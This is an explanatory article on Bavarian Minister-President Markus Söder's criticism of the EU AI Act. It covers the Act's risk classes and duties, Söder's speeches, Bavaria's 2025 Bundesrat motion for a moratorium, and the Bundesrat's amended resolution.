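# Markus Söder's criticism of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

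## What does the AI Act require, and what say does a Bavarian premier have in it?

Markus Söder, the Minister-President of Bavaria, is a prominent German critic of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In October 2025 he signed a motion asking Germany to seek an immediate moratorium on the EU's AI rules, which would halt new rules and the application of existing ones until the EU has revised them. As the head of a German state, Söder has no vote on the Act and can only press others to change it, chiefly the federal government.

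The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states vote, reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the final text in June 2024. According to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, lawmakers saw gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and feared that member states would break up the European market by passing diverging AI laws. To prevent this, the Act applies directly in every member state, and no state may restrict AI further unless the Act allows it. Germany also cannot suspend the rules, so a moratorium would have to come from the EU.

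### How the Act sorts AI systems

Smuha calls the Act essentially product safety legislation. Older EU laws require the maker of a toy or a lift to show that it is safe before selling it, and the AI Act applies the same idea to software. How much the maker has to show depends on the risk.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned eight practices, though many of the bans have exceptions. The banned practices include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits), harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases, and real-time facial recognition by police in public places.

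High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. They include software that sorts job applications, systems that score exams, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the compliance work the Act requires concerns these systems.

For another group of systems, the Act requires only transparency. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must mark the sound, images, video and text it produces as artificial. Anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it.

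The Act imposes duties only on the categories it names, so all other systems carry no new duties. The European Commission, which drafted the law, judges that the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU fall into this group, and gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The 2021 draft did not cover these models; lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Providers must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. A few models are so capable or widely used that they are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. Their providers must also evaluate the model, attack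 it on purpose to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other supervision under the Act.

### What a high-risk system costs its provider

Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, must run a risk-management system and check the quality of its data, partly to reduce discriminatory results. It must write documentation that allows an authority to judge the product, and build in automatic logs so that someone can trace a result later. It must also give customers clear information and make it possible for them to keep a human in charge.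 The system has to be accurate, robust and secure against attack.

Before the sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements, and the company must register it in an EU database. After the sale, the company must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

Technical standards are meant to make this manageable. If a provider follows the harmonised European standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. However, the standards bodies were still working on them when Smuha wrote her introduction. A company preparing early therefore knew its duties in outline but had no detailed specification for judging whether it had done enough.

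Before using an AI system, some customers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to rate a person's credit or to price life and health insurance.

The fines come in three steps, each with a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For most companies the higher of the two is the ceiling:

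- 35 million euros or 7 percent for a forbidden practice
- 15 million euros or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, including those of providers
- 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information

For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A manufacturer with 10 billion euros in turnover thus risks a fine of up to 300 million euros for neglecting a provider's duties, and a small firm with 20 million euros in turnover risks up to 600,000 euros. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover.

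The 2024 text brought the Act into application in stages:

| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, the supervisory structure, most rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remainder, including transparency duties and the high-risk duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment |
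| 2 August 2027 | The high-risk duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law |

When Söder signed the Bavarian motion in October 2025, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied. The high-risk duties were due to start ten months later for sensitive uses and 22 months later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed both dates. The Act's original text exempted most older systems. High-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the duties only if their design changed significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities had to comply by 2030.

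### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it is part of. The European Commission reproduces the article's 2024 wording in *Article 6*, an entry in its online guide to the law.

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A provider who relies on it must still document the reasoning and register the system.

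The product route matters more to Bavaria's makers of machines, cars and medical devices. It is based on Annex I, which lists existing EU product safety laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess the product before it goes on sale.

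Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the clear example of a camera system that detects a person inside a robot's work area and stops the machine. The definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever purpose its maker intended. In another of the Commission's examples, a car manufacturer may offer lane assistance purely for the driver's comfort, but the system is still a safety component because unexpected steering can cause a crash. AI that controls the closing of lift doors counts for the same reason.

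The definition excludes software that only makes a machine more efficient, or that checks qualities unrelated to safety, as long as its failure would not put anyone at risk. This exclusion matters just as much to industry, because much of the AI in a factory could fit that description. An engineer still has to work out what would happen if the software failed, which will not always be obvious.

Carmakers will meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements mainly through vehicle approval law. Articles 107 and 109 amend the EU's vehicle approval laws to oblige the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes later rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The 2024 text applied more directly to makers of machinery and medical devices. Where their products already needed an independent assessment, the Act added its own requirements. This overlap is the most concrete reason for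 a Bavarian government to take an interest in the law.

### Söder's offices and levers

Söder has been Minister-President of Bavaria since March 2018 and leader of the Christian Social Union (CSU) since January 2019. The CSU is a conservative party that runs only in Bavaria and works at federal level with its larger sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). He governs Bavaria in coalition with the Free Voters, a smaller party with roots in local politics.

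Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, belongs to the Free Voters, not to Söder's CSU. His statements on the AI Act are those of a minister in Söder's cabinet, not of Söder himself. Mehring has recently become more influential. After the Free Voters' long-time leader Hubert Aiwanger died in November 2026, the party nominated Mehring as federal chair and as one of two chairs in Bavaria, according to taz's *Nach Tod von Hubert Aiwanger* (2026). idowa's *Nach Aiwangers Tod* (2026) noted that a party conference still had to elect him.

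A premier who wants to change an EU law can start in the Bundesrat, the chamber through which the 16 state governments take part in federal and EU matters. Bavaria holds 6 of its 69 votes, so it needs allies for any majority. In domestic affairs the chamber can introduce bills, and some laws need its consent. In May 2026, for example, Söder announced a Bundesrat initiative to outlaw the expropriation of private housing companies. A motion about the AI Act has less force. If it passes, it becomes a resolution of opinion on what the states would like the federal government to do in Brussels, and the government may follow or ignore it.

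Söder has a more direct route through his party. The CSU joined the federal government in May 2025, alongside the CDU and the Social Democrats, and as CSU leader he can raise a subject with his coalition partners without a vote of the states. In *Verändern, um zu bewahren*, a government declaration setting out his programme to the Bavarian parliament, Söder (2026) described how this had worked with the EU's planned phase-out of combustion engines. He said he had fought in Berlin for a change of course, and that the federal government was now calling for an end to the rigid phase-out. This account of his influence is his own, and he mentioned that Winfried Kretschmann, the former premier of neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, had ended up on the same side. But the episode shows that a Bavarian complaint about European law has to go through the federal government.

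He can also speak in public, in parliament or at party events. His speeches aren't binding, but they can put pressure on people who have a vote. In the same declaration, Söder said he now behaves differently in Berlin because a CSU leader's traditional, temperamental Bavarian ritual tends to make decisions there harder.

None of this gives Söder a direct say in Brussels. The federal government casts Germany's vote in the Council, where it is one of 27 governments. The Commission must propose any amendment to the Act, and both the Council and the Parliament must then pass it, so Söder could win over the Bundesrat and the federal government and still not get the Act changed.

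Söder's government has money and reputation at stake in the outcome. By his count in May 2026, its main technology programme, the Hightech Agenda, has put about 6 billion euros into research and high technology since he took office. He credited his government's policy with 1,000 new professorships and more than 90 degree courses in AI. He also said that Meta, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their main sites or European headquarters in Bavaria. This overstates their presence, since several of them run large offices in Munich but Meta, Google and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland. The companies he named include some of the largest providers of general-purpose models. Bavarian firms such as BMW and Siemens Healthineers, which he praised in the same speech, make products in which AI can count as a safety component.

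## What has Söder himself said about AI and European rules?

Söder has seldom named the AI Act in his major speeches. He promoted AI and complained about European law in his government declarations of December 2023, June 2024 and May 2026, but did not mention the Act in any of them. Readers have to infer his reasons from what he said about technology, red tape and the planned phase-out of the combustion engine, his favourite example of a European mistake.

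### Two declarations while the Act became law

Söder gave the first declaration on 5 December 2023, at the start of a new parliamentary term. Negotiators in Brussels reached their compromise on the AI Act later that week. In *Damit Bayern stark und stabil bleibt*, Söder (2023) likened AI to a big bang that creates a new universe of knowledge, and expected it to revolutionise the world within 10 to 15 years. He wanted Bavaria to be at the very front. He mentioned the risks only in passing, as "many challenges", then described what the state was building, including Germany's first university devoted to AI, in Nuremberg.

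Elsewhere in the speech, Söder said the next Commission should lift the 2035 ban on new combustion engines, and that Europe should stop its constant bans and support more innovation and research. He also said that the EU passes three and a half new laws for every one it deletes. On farming, he argued that Germany had already lost its own capacity in computer chips and medicines, and should not drive agriculture out too through bans and requirements. Critics of the AI Act similarly fear that rules will push AI production abroad and leave Europe dependent on others, but Söder did not make that connection, and he said nothing about data protection. A day later, his digital minister, Mehring, attacked the planned AI Act by name in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Digitalminister Mehring warnt vor „Bürokratiefrust statt Innovationslust“* (2023).

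Söder gave the second declaration on 13 June 2024, the day the European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act. Its main subjects were red tape, energy and the economy. In *Modernisierungs- und Beschleunigungsprogramm Bayern 2030*, Söder (2024) told parliament that his government had collected 700 suggestions for cutting bureaucracy during months of talks with businesses, chambers of commerce, craft guilds and voluntary organisations. About 80 percent of them concerned federal or European law, which Bavaria cannot change by itself. Söder promised to take these up through the Bundesrat, and inside the federal government if his coalition's parties ever joined it. The motion on the AI Act followed in the Bundesrat 16 months later.

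He also repeated the figure of three and a half new EU acts for each one repealed. Bavaria, by contrast, was to scrap two old laws for every new one, and he wanted Berlin and Brussels to adopt a similar limit.

Neither figure is strong evidence about the AI Act. The 80 percent combines federal and European law without showing the share from Brussels, and it counts suggestions, not costs. The second figure, for which Söder gave no source, counts a minor technical act the same as a major law. It also does not reflect that one EU regulation can replace 27 national ones, which was part of the AI Act's purpose. Bavaria created some of the burden itself. Söder acknowledged in the same speech that the state had been applying procurement law more strictly than the EU requires.

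Söder said his government was for data security but against excessive data protection. He announced a review of Bavaria's own rules and did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that governs most of the field. He also wanted to use AI throughout the public administration.

In June 2024, Söder announced a two-year moratorium on all statistical reporting duties under Bavarian law and said he would push for a general one at federal and European level. In May 2026, he told parliament that Bavaria would abolish the duties it had suspended. State statistics are a far smaller matter than the AI Act, but the episode bears on the motion because it shows that Söder has treated a moratorium as a step towards repeal.

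In both speeches, Söder blamed Germany's weak economy on the federal government, at a time when the CSU was in opposition in Berlin. His evidence was that other countries were growing through the same crises, and in 2024 he asked why all the others in Europe were coming through better. This argument fits badly with a case against EU law, because those countries live under the same EU rules. European law might still hold back the whole continent against the United States and Asia, which he named in 2023 as Bavaria's real competitors, but differences in growth within Europe can't show that.

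### From better implementation to a moratorium

Söder's fellow premiers named the AI Act in a resolution they agreed on 12 March 2025, shortly after the federal election. *Technologische Souveränität sichern* (2025) came from the Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz, the conference of state premiers, in which all 16 states take part. The premiers warned that excessive regulation could slow or prevent innovation, especially in small companies and start-ups. They asked the federal government to press the Commission for unbureaucratic, innovation-friendly implementation of the Act.

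The premiers wanted trustworthy AI to remain the goal and trademark of AI "Made in Europe", and they did not ask for a delay. They demanded that independent experts be able to examine AI models for critical infrastructure and other security-relevant uses, and called for regular checks for security risks, bias and possible manipulation. Premiers from several parties supported the resolution, so it can't be quoted as Söder's own view. The states' common position in March 2025 was to improve how the Act worked, and they also demanded oversight.

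In September 2025 Söder spoke at two conferences on AI. The first was the DLD Future Hub in Munich, on 10 and 11 September. According to Bayern Innovativ's *What remains of the DLD Future Hub* (2025), he, Mehring and the science minister Markus Blume presented Bavaria as a pioneer in AI and supported trustworthy systems and digital sovereignty (roughly, less dependence on foreign technology). The summary describes the three men's remarks together, so it is hard to tell who stressed what. Trustworthy AI is also a declared aim of the AI Act.

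The second event was the newspaper *Welt*'s AI summit in Berlin. Its publisher, Axel Springer, hosted the summit in the last week of September, according to an attendee's account, *I spent 2 days at Axel Springer's AI summit* (2025). *German Leaders Urge Looser AI Rules and Big Compute Investment*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Söder called for more optimism and more money for future technologies, and put innovation ahead of "excessive controls". The article paraphrases him, so that phrase may not be his.

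CDU politicians also took part. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, wanted to loosen the consent rules for using medical data, while Julia Klöckner, the president of the federal parliament, asked for a balance between allowing progress and preventing harm.

On 7 October 2025 Söder signed the letter that sent Bavaria's motion to the Bundesrat. The letter, printed with the motion (Bundesrat, 2025), is a formality submitting the text on the basis of a cabinet decision. His signature makes him politically responsible for the demand, but the reasoning is his government's. The idea of a moratorium came from Mehring, who says he first proposed it in May 2025 (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026).

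### Fire, the wheel and the steam engine

When Söder gave his third declaration on 21 May 2026, he had been asking for a moratorium for more than seven months, but he still did not mention the AI Act. He spoke about AI in grander terms than before, telling parliament that digitalisation and AI are as fundamental as the inventions of fire, the wheel and the steam engine put together. He asked who would be first to read a person's medical future from a drop of blood, build neural chips that let paralysed people move, or make humanoid robots for factories and homes. He said all this could become reality in 10 to 15 years, and that a country either takes part or falls behind.

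Some of these products are the kind the AI Act regulates. A blood test that predicts disease is a medical product, so AI in such a test could count as high-risk under the Act's 2024 text. Söder talked about investment and did not explain what the Act would cost a Bavarian manufacturer or which of its duties he would remove.

Part of that investment would come with EU backing. Bavaria is bidding to host one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI, in Schweinfurt. Söder described the industrial town as going through a transformation and hoped for a "mega-investment". He thus objects to particular European rules and bans, but welcomes European help when it speeds up something he wants. In 2024 he also welcomed an EU directive that makes it easier to designate areas where power lines can be built faster.

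Söder's sharpest criticism of European law in May 2026 was again about cars. He called the rigid phase-out of the combustion engine a major own goal in industrial policy and one reason jobs at car suppliers are at risk. He also announced that Bavaria would merge its two data protection supervisory authorities into one, which changes who enforces the rules in Bavaria but not the European rules themselves.

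His explanation for Germany's troubles had changed too. In 2024 he had called the crisis home-made. Now that the CSU was part of the federal government, he said that Germany was responsible for none of the recent crises and that they had all come from outside. He listed the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, American tariffs and subsidised competition from China, but not AI regulation.

### The argument behind the speeches

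Taken together, the three declarations contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will change the economy as deeply as the great inventions of the past, and will do so within 10 to 15 years.
2. A country or region either takes part in this change or falls behind.
3. Without economic success, Germany can't maintain its welfare state or the social peace on which its democracy depends.
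4. Rules and bans slow companies down, and most of them come from Berlin and Brussels.
5. Europe should therefore ban and regulate less, and put more into research and innovation.

A supporter of the AI Act could accept the first three premises, because if AI is going to matter that much, there is also more reason to make sure it works safely. The argument then depends on the fourth premise, which is too general to settle the question. Söder himself accepts that some rules are worth having, so he would also need to show that the Act's duties slow companies down more than they protect people. He did not argue for this in the declarations, but his government tried to in the motion.

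Söder's main example is the combustion engine phase-out, which he opposes because it rules out a technology. He wants lawmakers to leave the choice of technology open. That objection doesn't fit the AI Act, which bans eight practices but no technology and imposes no new duties for most AI systems. His complaints about paperwork for small businesses are more relevant, because the Act mainly requires providers of high-risk systems to test, document and monitor them.

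The successes Söder lists also make the harm harder to see. In May 2026 he reported that Bavaria had received 40 percent of Germany's venture capital in 2025, a billion euros more than in 2024, and that Deutsche Telekom was putting a billion euros into an AI data centre in Munich. The AI Act was already in force by then, but its high-risk duties did not yet apply, so these figures can't show whether those duties would do damage.

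### Stricter rules for the platforms

On 21 October 2026, Söder called for more European regulation at the Medientage München, a large media industry conference. His audience was worried about its dependence on American technology companies. According to Knauth (2026), *Söder: Europa muss bei Medienregulierung schneller werden*, which draws on agency material, he said that German media law still reflected a world that no longer exists. He wanted European rules on who controls access to media content, how companies pay for it and who decides about content. This time he criticised Brussels for working too slowly.

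He was thinking mainly of political influence. In *Söder für stärkere Regulierungen von Social Media*, an AFP report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, he spoke of "poison" entering the debate from outside. One of his examples was the congratulations Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump sent to the far-right AfD after it won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt. He said that Russia influences German debate through its bloggers and that the United States controls the algorithms through its companies. He also wanted Europe to protect intellectual property better.

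This can be consistent with his criticism of AI rules. The high-risk duties address unsafe products and unfair decisions, and their cost falls partly on Bavarian manufacturers, whereas the media rules he wants address the power of a few platforms over public debate and would mostly burden foreign companies. The Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz had already combined these positions in its resolution of March 2025, which called for lighter AI regulation, described AI in social media as a growing challenge for democracy, and asked for European solutions on intellectual property.

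Söder's two positions conflict where the AI Act covers the harms he described in Munich. A halt to all existing AI rules would also suspend the Act's duties on copyright and on marking AI-generated content, which could help the publishers and voters he wants to protect. He could avoid the conflict by demanding a halt only to the high-risk duties for industry.

Söder's statements about the companies are also in some tension. In May 2026 he said that, despite justified criticism of some things happening in the United States, it was important for Bavaria that Meta and Google had major offices there. Five months later he warned that Washington controls the algorithms through its companies. The two statements can both be true, but strict European platform rules would hit some of the investors he courts.

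His government has asked for special consideration for German media under the AI Act. In an answer that the Bayerischer Landtag published in 2026, Söder's State Chancellery cited a resolution that the states' broadcasting commission had passed in June with Bavaria's support. The commission drew attention to the particular features of radio and the special position of editorial media when authorities interpret Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties. The states are also preparing a treaty on digital media. Ballweber (2026) explained in *Warten auf den Staatsvertrag* that it is meant to curb the power of the large platforms.

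## What did the motion for a moratorium demand, and what did the Bundesrat make of it?

Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, later wanted to halt the AI Act, but he first worried that it might never become law. On 4 December 2023, two days before a decisive round of negotiations in Brussels, he warned that failure would be a declaration of bankruptcy by the EU. He argued in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Vor der EU-Entscheidung zu KI* (2023) that the White House had issued an order on powerful AI models, that Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, and that Europe had to avoid both a stalemate and overregulation.

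On 6 December Mehring criticised the draft itself, calling it badly crafted. He feared that a flood of documentation and transparency duties would suffocate European companies. According to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's press release, the risk classes were also still so unclear that companies could face heavy fines for choosing the wrong one. In both statements Mehring wanted a law that was light and clear enough for companies to follow, and he blamed the federal government, then a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, for neglecting the negotiations.

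Mehring says he proposed a moratorium in May 2025. This is consistent with the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Mehring fordert Moratorium für den AI Act* (2025), a November press release that describes him as having demanded a pause for months. How long a pause he wanted is less clear. In 2026 the Bayerische Staatsregierung quoted him describing his original demand as a postponement of the Act's central deadlines, especially for high-risk systems. The Bavarian motion went much further than the demand he described.

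By 7 October 2025 the cabinet had adopted the idea. In a letter that day, Söder asked the Bundesrat to put the motion on its agenda for 17 October and then pass it to the committees. The government announced the decision a day later in *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2025). Mehring said there that the EU must at least harmonise its existing rules if Europe was to keep up with Asia and the United States. Eric Beißwenger, the minister for European affairs and a member of Söder's CSU, was harsher, calling the Act in its current form an attack on Bavaria's technology-minded small and medium-sized companies. The announcement contains no statement by Söder.

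### Bavaria's complaints

The motion (Bundesrat document 569/25) contains eight points of findings and three of demands. Bavaria began by accepting that AI carries considerable risks for companies, citizens and society, and that these risks call for effective regulation. It also welcomed uniform rules across the EU, but argued that the AI Act was increasingly becoming a "brake on AI" that threatened economic development and put European companies at a disadvantage on the world market.

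Bavaria gave no figures for this and no example of a company abandoning a product or moving an investment elsewhere. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so any damage from them could only have come from preparation and uncertainty.

According to the motion, the burden is heaviest for industries that build hardware. A car or a machine contains parts and software from many suppliers, and its maker can hardly trace who is responsible for what. American software companies control the whole life cycle of their AI and therefore cope better with the rules, which Bavaria called paradoxical. The claim about hardware makers is plausible, because a provider must document data and design decisions that may lie with a supplier. But Article 25 of the Act addresses part of the problem by generally requiring suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical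 access the provider will get.

Bavaria also saw a conflict between the AI Act and data protection law. The AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be as complete and free of errors as possible, while the GDPR requires companies to collect as little personal data as they can. Where the two laws conflict, data protection takes precedence. The conflict is real but narrower than Bavaria suggested, because the Act requires completeness only in view of the system's intended purpose, a condition Bavaria left out when it quoted the passage. Much industrial data, such as the vibration readings of a motor, is also not personal data. The Bundesrat (2026) later published committee recommendations that again called for a clear separation of duties under the two laws.

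Bavaria also objected to two of the Act's definitions. It found the definition of an AI system so vague that users often can't tell which rules apply to them, and it thought that organisations become providers too easily. An organisation counts as a provider if it develops a system for its own use or substantially changes an existing one, so a public authority that adapts software it has bought can take on a provider's duties.

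Bavaria's other complaints had less to do with industry. The Commission can change the list of sensitive uses in Annex III and, under certain conditions, delete exemptions from the high-risk class. Bavaria called these powers excessive. It warned that police forces could face new requirements without time to prepare, and that companies might then not offer them products. It also argued that the Act does not distinguish enough between businesses and police or prosecutors, and that the EU had exceeded its powers by restricting the work of security authorities. The motion contains no legal reasoning for the claim that the EU exceeded its powers. Bavaria wrote that the effects of fundamental rights impact assessments were not yet foreseeable, but that the work involved could presumably be considerable.

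### A machine maker under two laws

Bavaria complained about double regulation but did not work through an example. The ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, published a position paper in June 2025, *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, that contains the material for one.

A company might build packaging machines with an AI camera system that stops the blades when a hand comes too close. If EU machinery law requires an independent check of the camera system, the system is also high-risk under the 2024 text of the AI Act.

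The company first has to work out which parts of the machine are affected. The camera system clearly has a safety function, but the software that guides the gripper arm is harder to classify. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a safety component to be intended for a safety function, while under the AI Act it is enough that a failure would endanger people. The ZVEI pointed out that the same product can therefore be a safety component under one law and not under the other. Checking this takes considerable effort, even if the part turns out not to be affected.

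The company must then find out which of the AI Act's requirements go beyond what it already does under machinery law, for example in risk management. But it does not need two separate approvals, because Article 43 of the Act makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that product law already prescribes. Bavaria's objection to parallel procedures overstated the problem for this kind of company. The extra work lies mainly in the additional requirements and documents.

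The ZVEI expected the harmonised standards about two years later than planned. Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer skip an independent check if it has followed such standards, which it can't do while they are missing. The ZVEI therefore feared a rush on the testing bodies. It also cited a Commission study according to which the conformity assessment of an AI product can cost more than 300,000 euros. That would be a far more serious sum for a firm that builds a few dozen special machines a year than for a manufacturer that sells thousands of identical units.

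In a ZVEI survey of its members, 65 percent of companies did not yet know how they would implement the Act, and only 30 percent thought it increased legal certainty. An association's survey of its own members is weak evidence of economic damage, but it suggests many affected companies were confused.

The packaging company could also become a provider without meaning to. According to the minutes of the Bundesrat's December 2025 session, *Plenarprotokoll 1060* (2025), Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary in the federal digital ministry, asked what happens when a mid-sized firm trains an AI model, probably an American one, on data from its own machines. The firm might be only a user of the model or its provider, and the difference in paperwork is large. Jarzombek feared that companies would wait for years to see what others did. On this point, the federal government supported Bavaria's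 complaint.

### The demands

Bavaria wanted the federal government to press the EU for the following changes:

- clearer definitions, and no overlapping or contradictory rules
- a clearer and smaller high-risk category
- less bureaucracy, and provider duties that companies can meet in practice
- fewer duties to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments
- AI checks within the existing procedures of each sector, as far as possible
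- more places in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision, and an automatic presumption that a system conforms to the law once it has passed such a test
- graduated rules for security authorities, or a full or partial exemption like the one for the military and intelligence services

It also called for the EU to be able to adjust details such as risk thresholds quickly as technology advances. This is hard to reconcile with its complaint about the Commission, whose power to change the high-risk list is meant to let the EU react without passing a new law.

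Point 10 of the motion called for an immediate moratorium, to last until the EU had implemented Bavaria's demands. It had no end date and might never have ended, since 27 governments and the European Parliament would first have had to rewrite the law. Bavaria did not limit the moratorium to the high-risk duties, the subject of most of its complaints. Taken literally, it would also have suspended the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation, which the motion does not criticise.

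In point 11, Bavaria called on the federal government to use all the leeway the Act allows when implementing it in Germany, and to keep simple rule-based software out of the Act's scope. It also wanted the federal government to supervise high-risk systems in the private sector and pay for this supervision, but to avoid any arrangement that would give it oversight of AI in state authorities.

Bavaria acknowledged considerable risks from AI but made no demand about general-purpose models. Its motion does not mention them, though the adjustable thresholds it wanted might affect them. Bavaria did not take up Mehring's 2023 argument that American and British efforts on powerful models were a reason for Europe to act. It also left out the ZVEI's request that the original makers of language models bear the duties, rather than the industrial companies that adapt them.

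### What the committees objected to

Five Bundesrat committees examined the motion. By the time they reported, the Commission had proposed its AI omnibus, which would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. In the recommendations that the Bundesrat published on 8 December 2025, the committee on EU affairs, which was in charge, and the economic committee favoured adopting the motion unchanged. The committees for labour and social affairs, digital affairs and the interior wanted amendments, though their objections were not all the same.

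The labour committee found that Bavaria had not shown why the Act was holding back the economy. The digital committee was milder, treating it as undisputed that the Act causes costs, especially for small companies and start-ups, but rejecting the claim that it threatened the economy as a whole. The digital committee's judgement seems right, given how little evidence Bavaria had offered.

The labour committee also noted that the Bundesrat had taken the opposite view five months earlier. The Bundesrat's *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent* (2025), an opinion of 11 July on the Commission's plans for AI, called the Act an important milestone for trust in AI. The chamber wanted the Act implemented on schedule and considered a delay undesirable, especially for high-risk uses. It even asked for binding fundamental rights assessments of AI at all risk levels in public administration.

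The Bundesrat's July opinion plainly contradicts Bavaria's motion, but the committee overstated the contradiction when it claimed that the opinion rejected presumptions of conformity. The Bundesrat had only warned that simplification must not undermine important requirements such as conformity assessments.

All three committees opposed the moratorium. They agreed that the Act had defects, but argued that a halt would delay work already under way in Brussels and Berlin to make the Act clearer and less bureaucratic. They also argued that uncertainty would probably grow for a time, which could harm competitiveness. Bavaria had promised that a halt would give companies planning certainty. The committees have the better argument about a moratorium without an end date, because companies would not know when the duties might return or in what form. A postponement to a fixed date would avoid much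 of this problem.

The labour committee warned that software that rates staff or helps decide on hiring and promotion can reinforce discriminatory patterns. It saw fundamental rights impact assessments as a central safeguard against this. Bavaria's only argument against the assessments was that they would presumably create extra work.

The digital committee argued against the automatic presumption of conformity after sandbox tests. Sandboxes do not carry out conformity assessments and may not be qualified to do so. They help companies while a product is still in development, whereas a conformity assessment examines the finished product. If a sandbox test also led to approval, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about risks they should discuss with supervisors. The Act already allows authorities to give reasonable credit for participation in a sandbox, and the committee did not want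 to go further.

The labour committee defended the Commission's power to change the high-risk list, because technology could otherwise develop faster than the protection of fundamental rights. It argued that member states' experts see the drafts in good time and that the Council can still object afterwards. If police forces learn of changes too late, it said, the cause is more likely poor communication. The committee nevertheless kept Bavaria's request for suitable lead times and added a request to involve experts.

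Finally, the three committees wanted to delete Bavaria's refusal of federal oversight. They argued that the states would otherwise have to build their own supervisory bodies and recruit scarce specialists, and might interpret the Act differently. The Bundesrat (2025) had used similar arguments on 17 October, when it adopted a resolution proposed by Baden-Württemberg. The states asked the federal government to also supervise AI in machines, medical devices and similar products, and to work towards EU supervision in the long run. They expected to be unable to prove the expertise the Act requires of supervisors, because they would be competing with companies and each other for the few specialists available.

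### The vote of 19 December 2025

Nobody from Bavaria argued for the motion in the plenary session. Söder spoke that day, but about pensions. Florian Herrmann chaired the item on AI, just after failing to persuade the chamber to support a Bavarian lawsuit against the EU's soil monitoring directive.

Dörte Schall, a minister from Rhineland-Palatinate, spoke against a moratorium. She said the Act was not a brake and that companies and citizens needed it for trust and legal certainty. She also called postponing deadlines inappropriate, but said that the Commission's omnibus proposals, which included a postponement, addressed the states' main concerns. Jarzombek welcomed the proposed delay for high-risk systems and did not mention the moratorium.

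The chamber then voted by show of hands. According to the Bundesrat, every amendment put to the vote won a majority, as did the amended resolution as a whole, but the minutes give no numbers. The main changes appear when one compares Bavaria's motion with the text that the Bundesrat adopted:

| Subject | Bavaria's motion | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effect | The Act is increasingly a brake on AI | The EU should prevent it from becoming one; ethical principles are a competitive advantage |
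| Commission's power over the high-risk list | Excessive; at least set lead times | No criticism of the power itself; lead times or expert involvement |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Fewer duties | No demand |
| AI checks in sector procedures | Replace parallel procedures | Integrate where possible, but keep conformity checks by supervisory authorities |
| Sandboxes | More capacity and an automatic presumption of conformity | More capacity |
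| Moratorium | Immediate halt until the EU meets the demands | Immediate, priority action on the demands |
| Federal oversight of AI in state authorities | Avoid it | No demand |
| Security authorities | Graduated rules or exemption | Unchanged |

The Bundesrat dropped Bavaria's demand for a moratorium but kept most of its complaints. It adopted the passages on hardware industries, data protection, vague definitions and the broad concept of a provider almost word for word. It also kept the remark that fundamental rights impact assessments would presumably cause considerable work, but no longer asked the EU to reduce them. On one point it was stricter than the Act, insisting that supervisory authorities carry out conformity checks. The Act leaves many of these checks to the provider and others to independent testing bodies.

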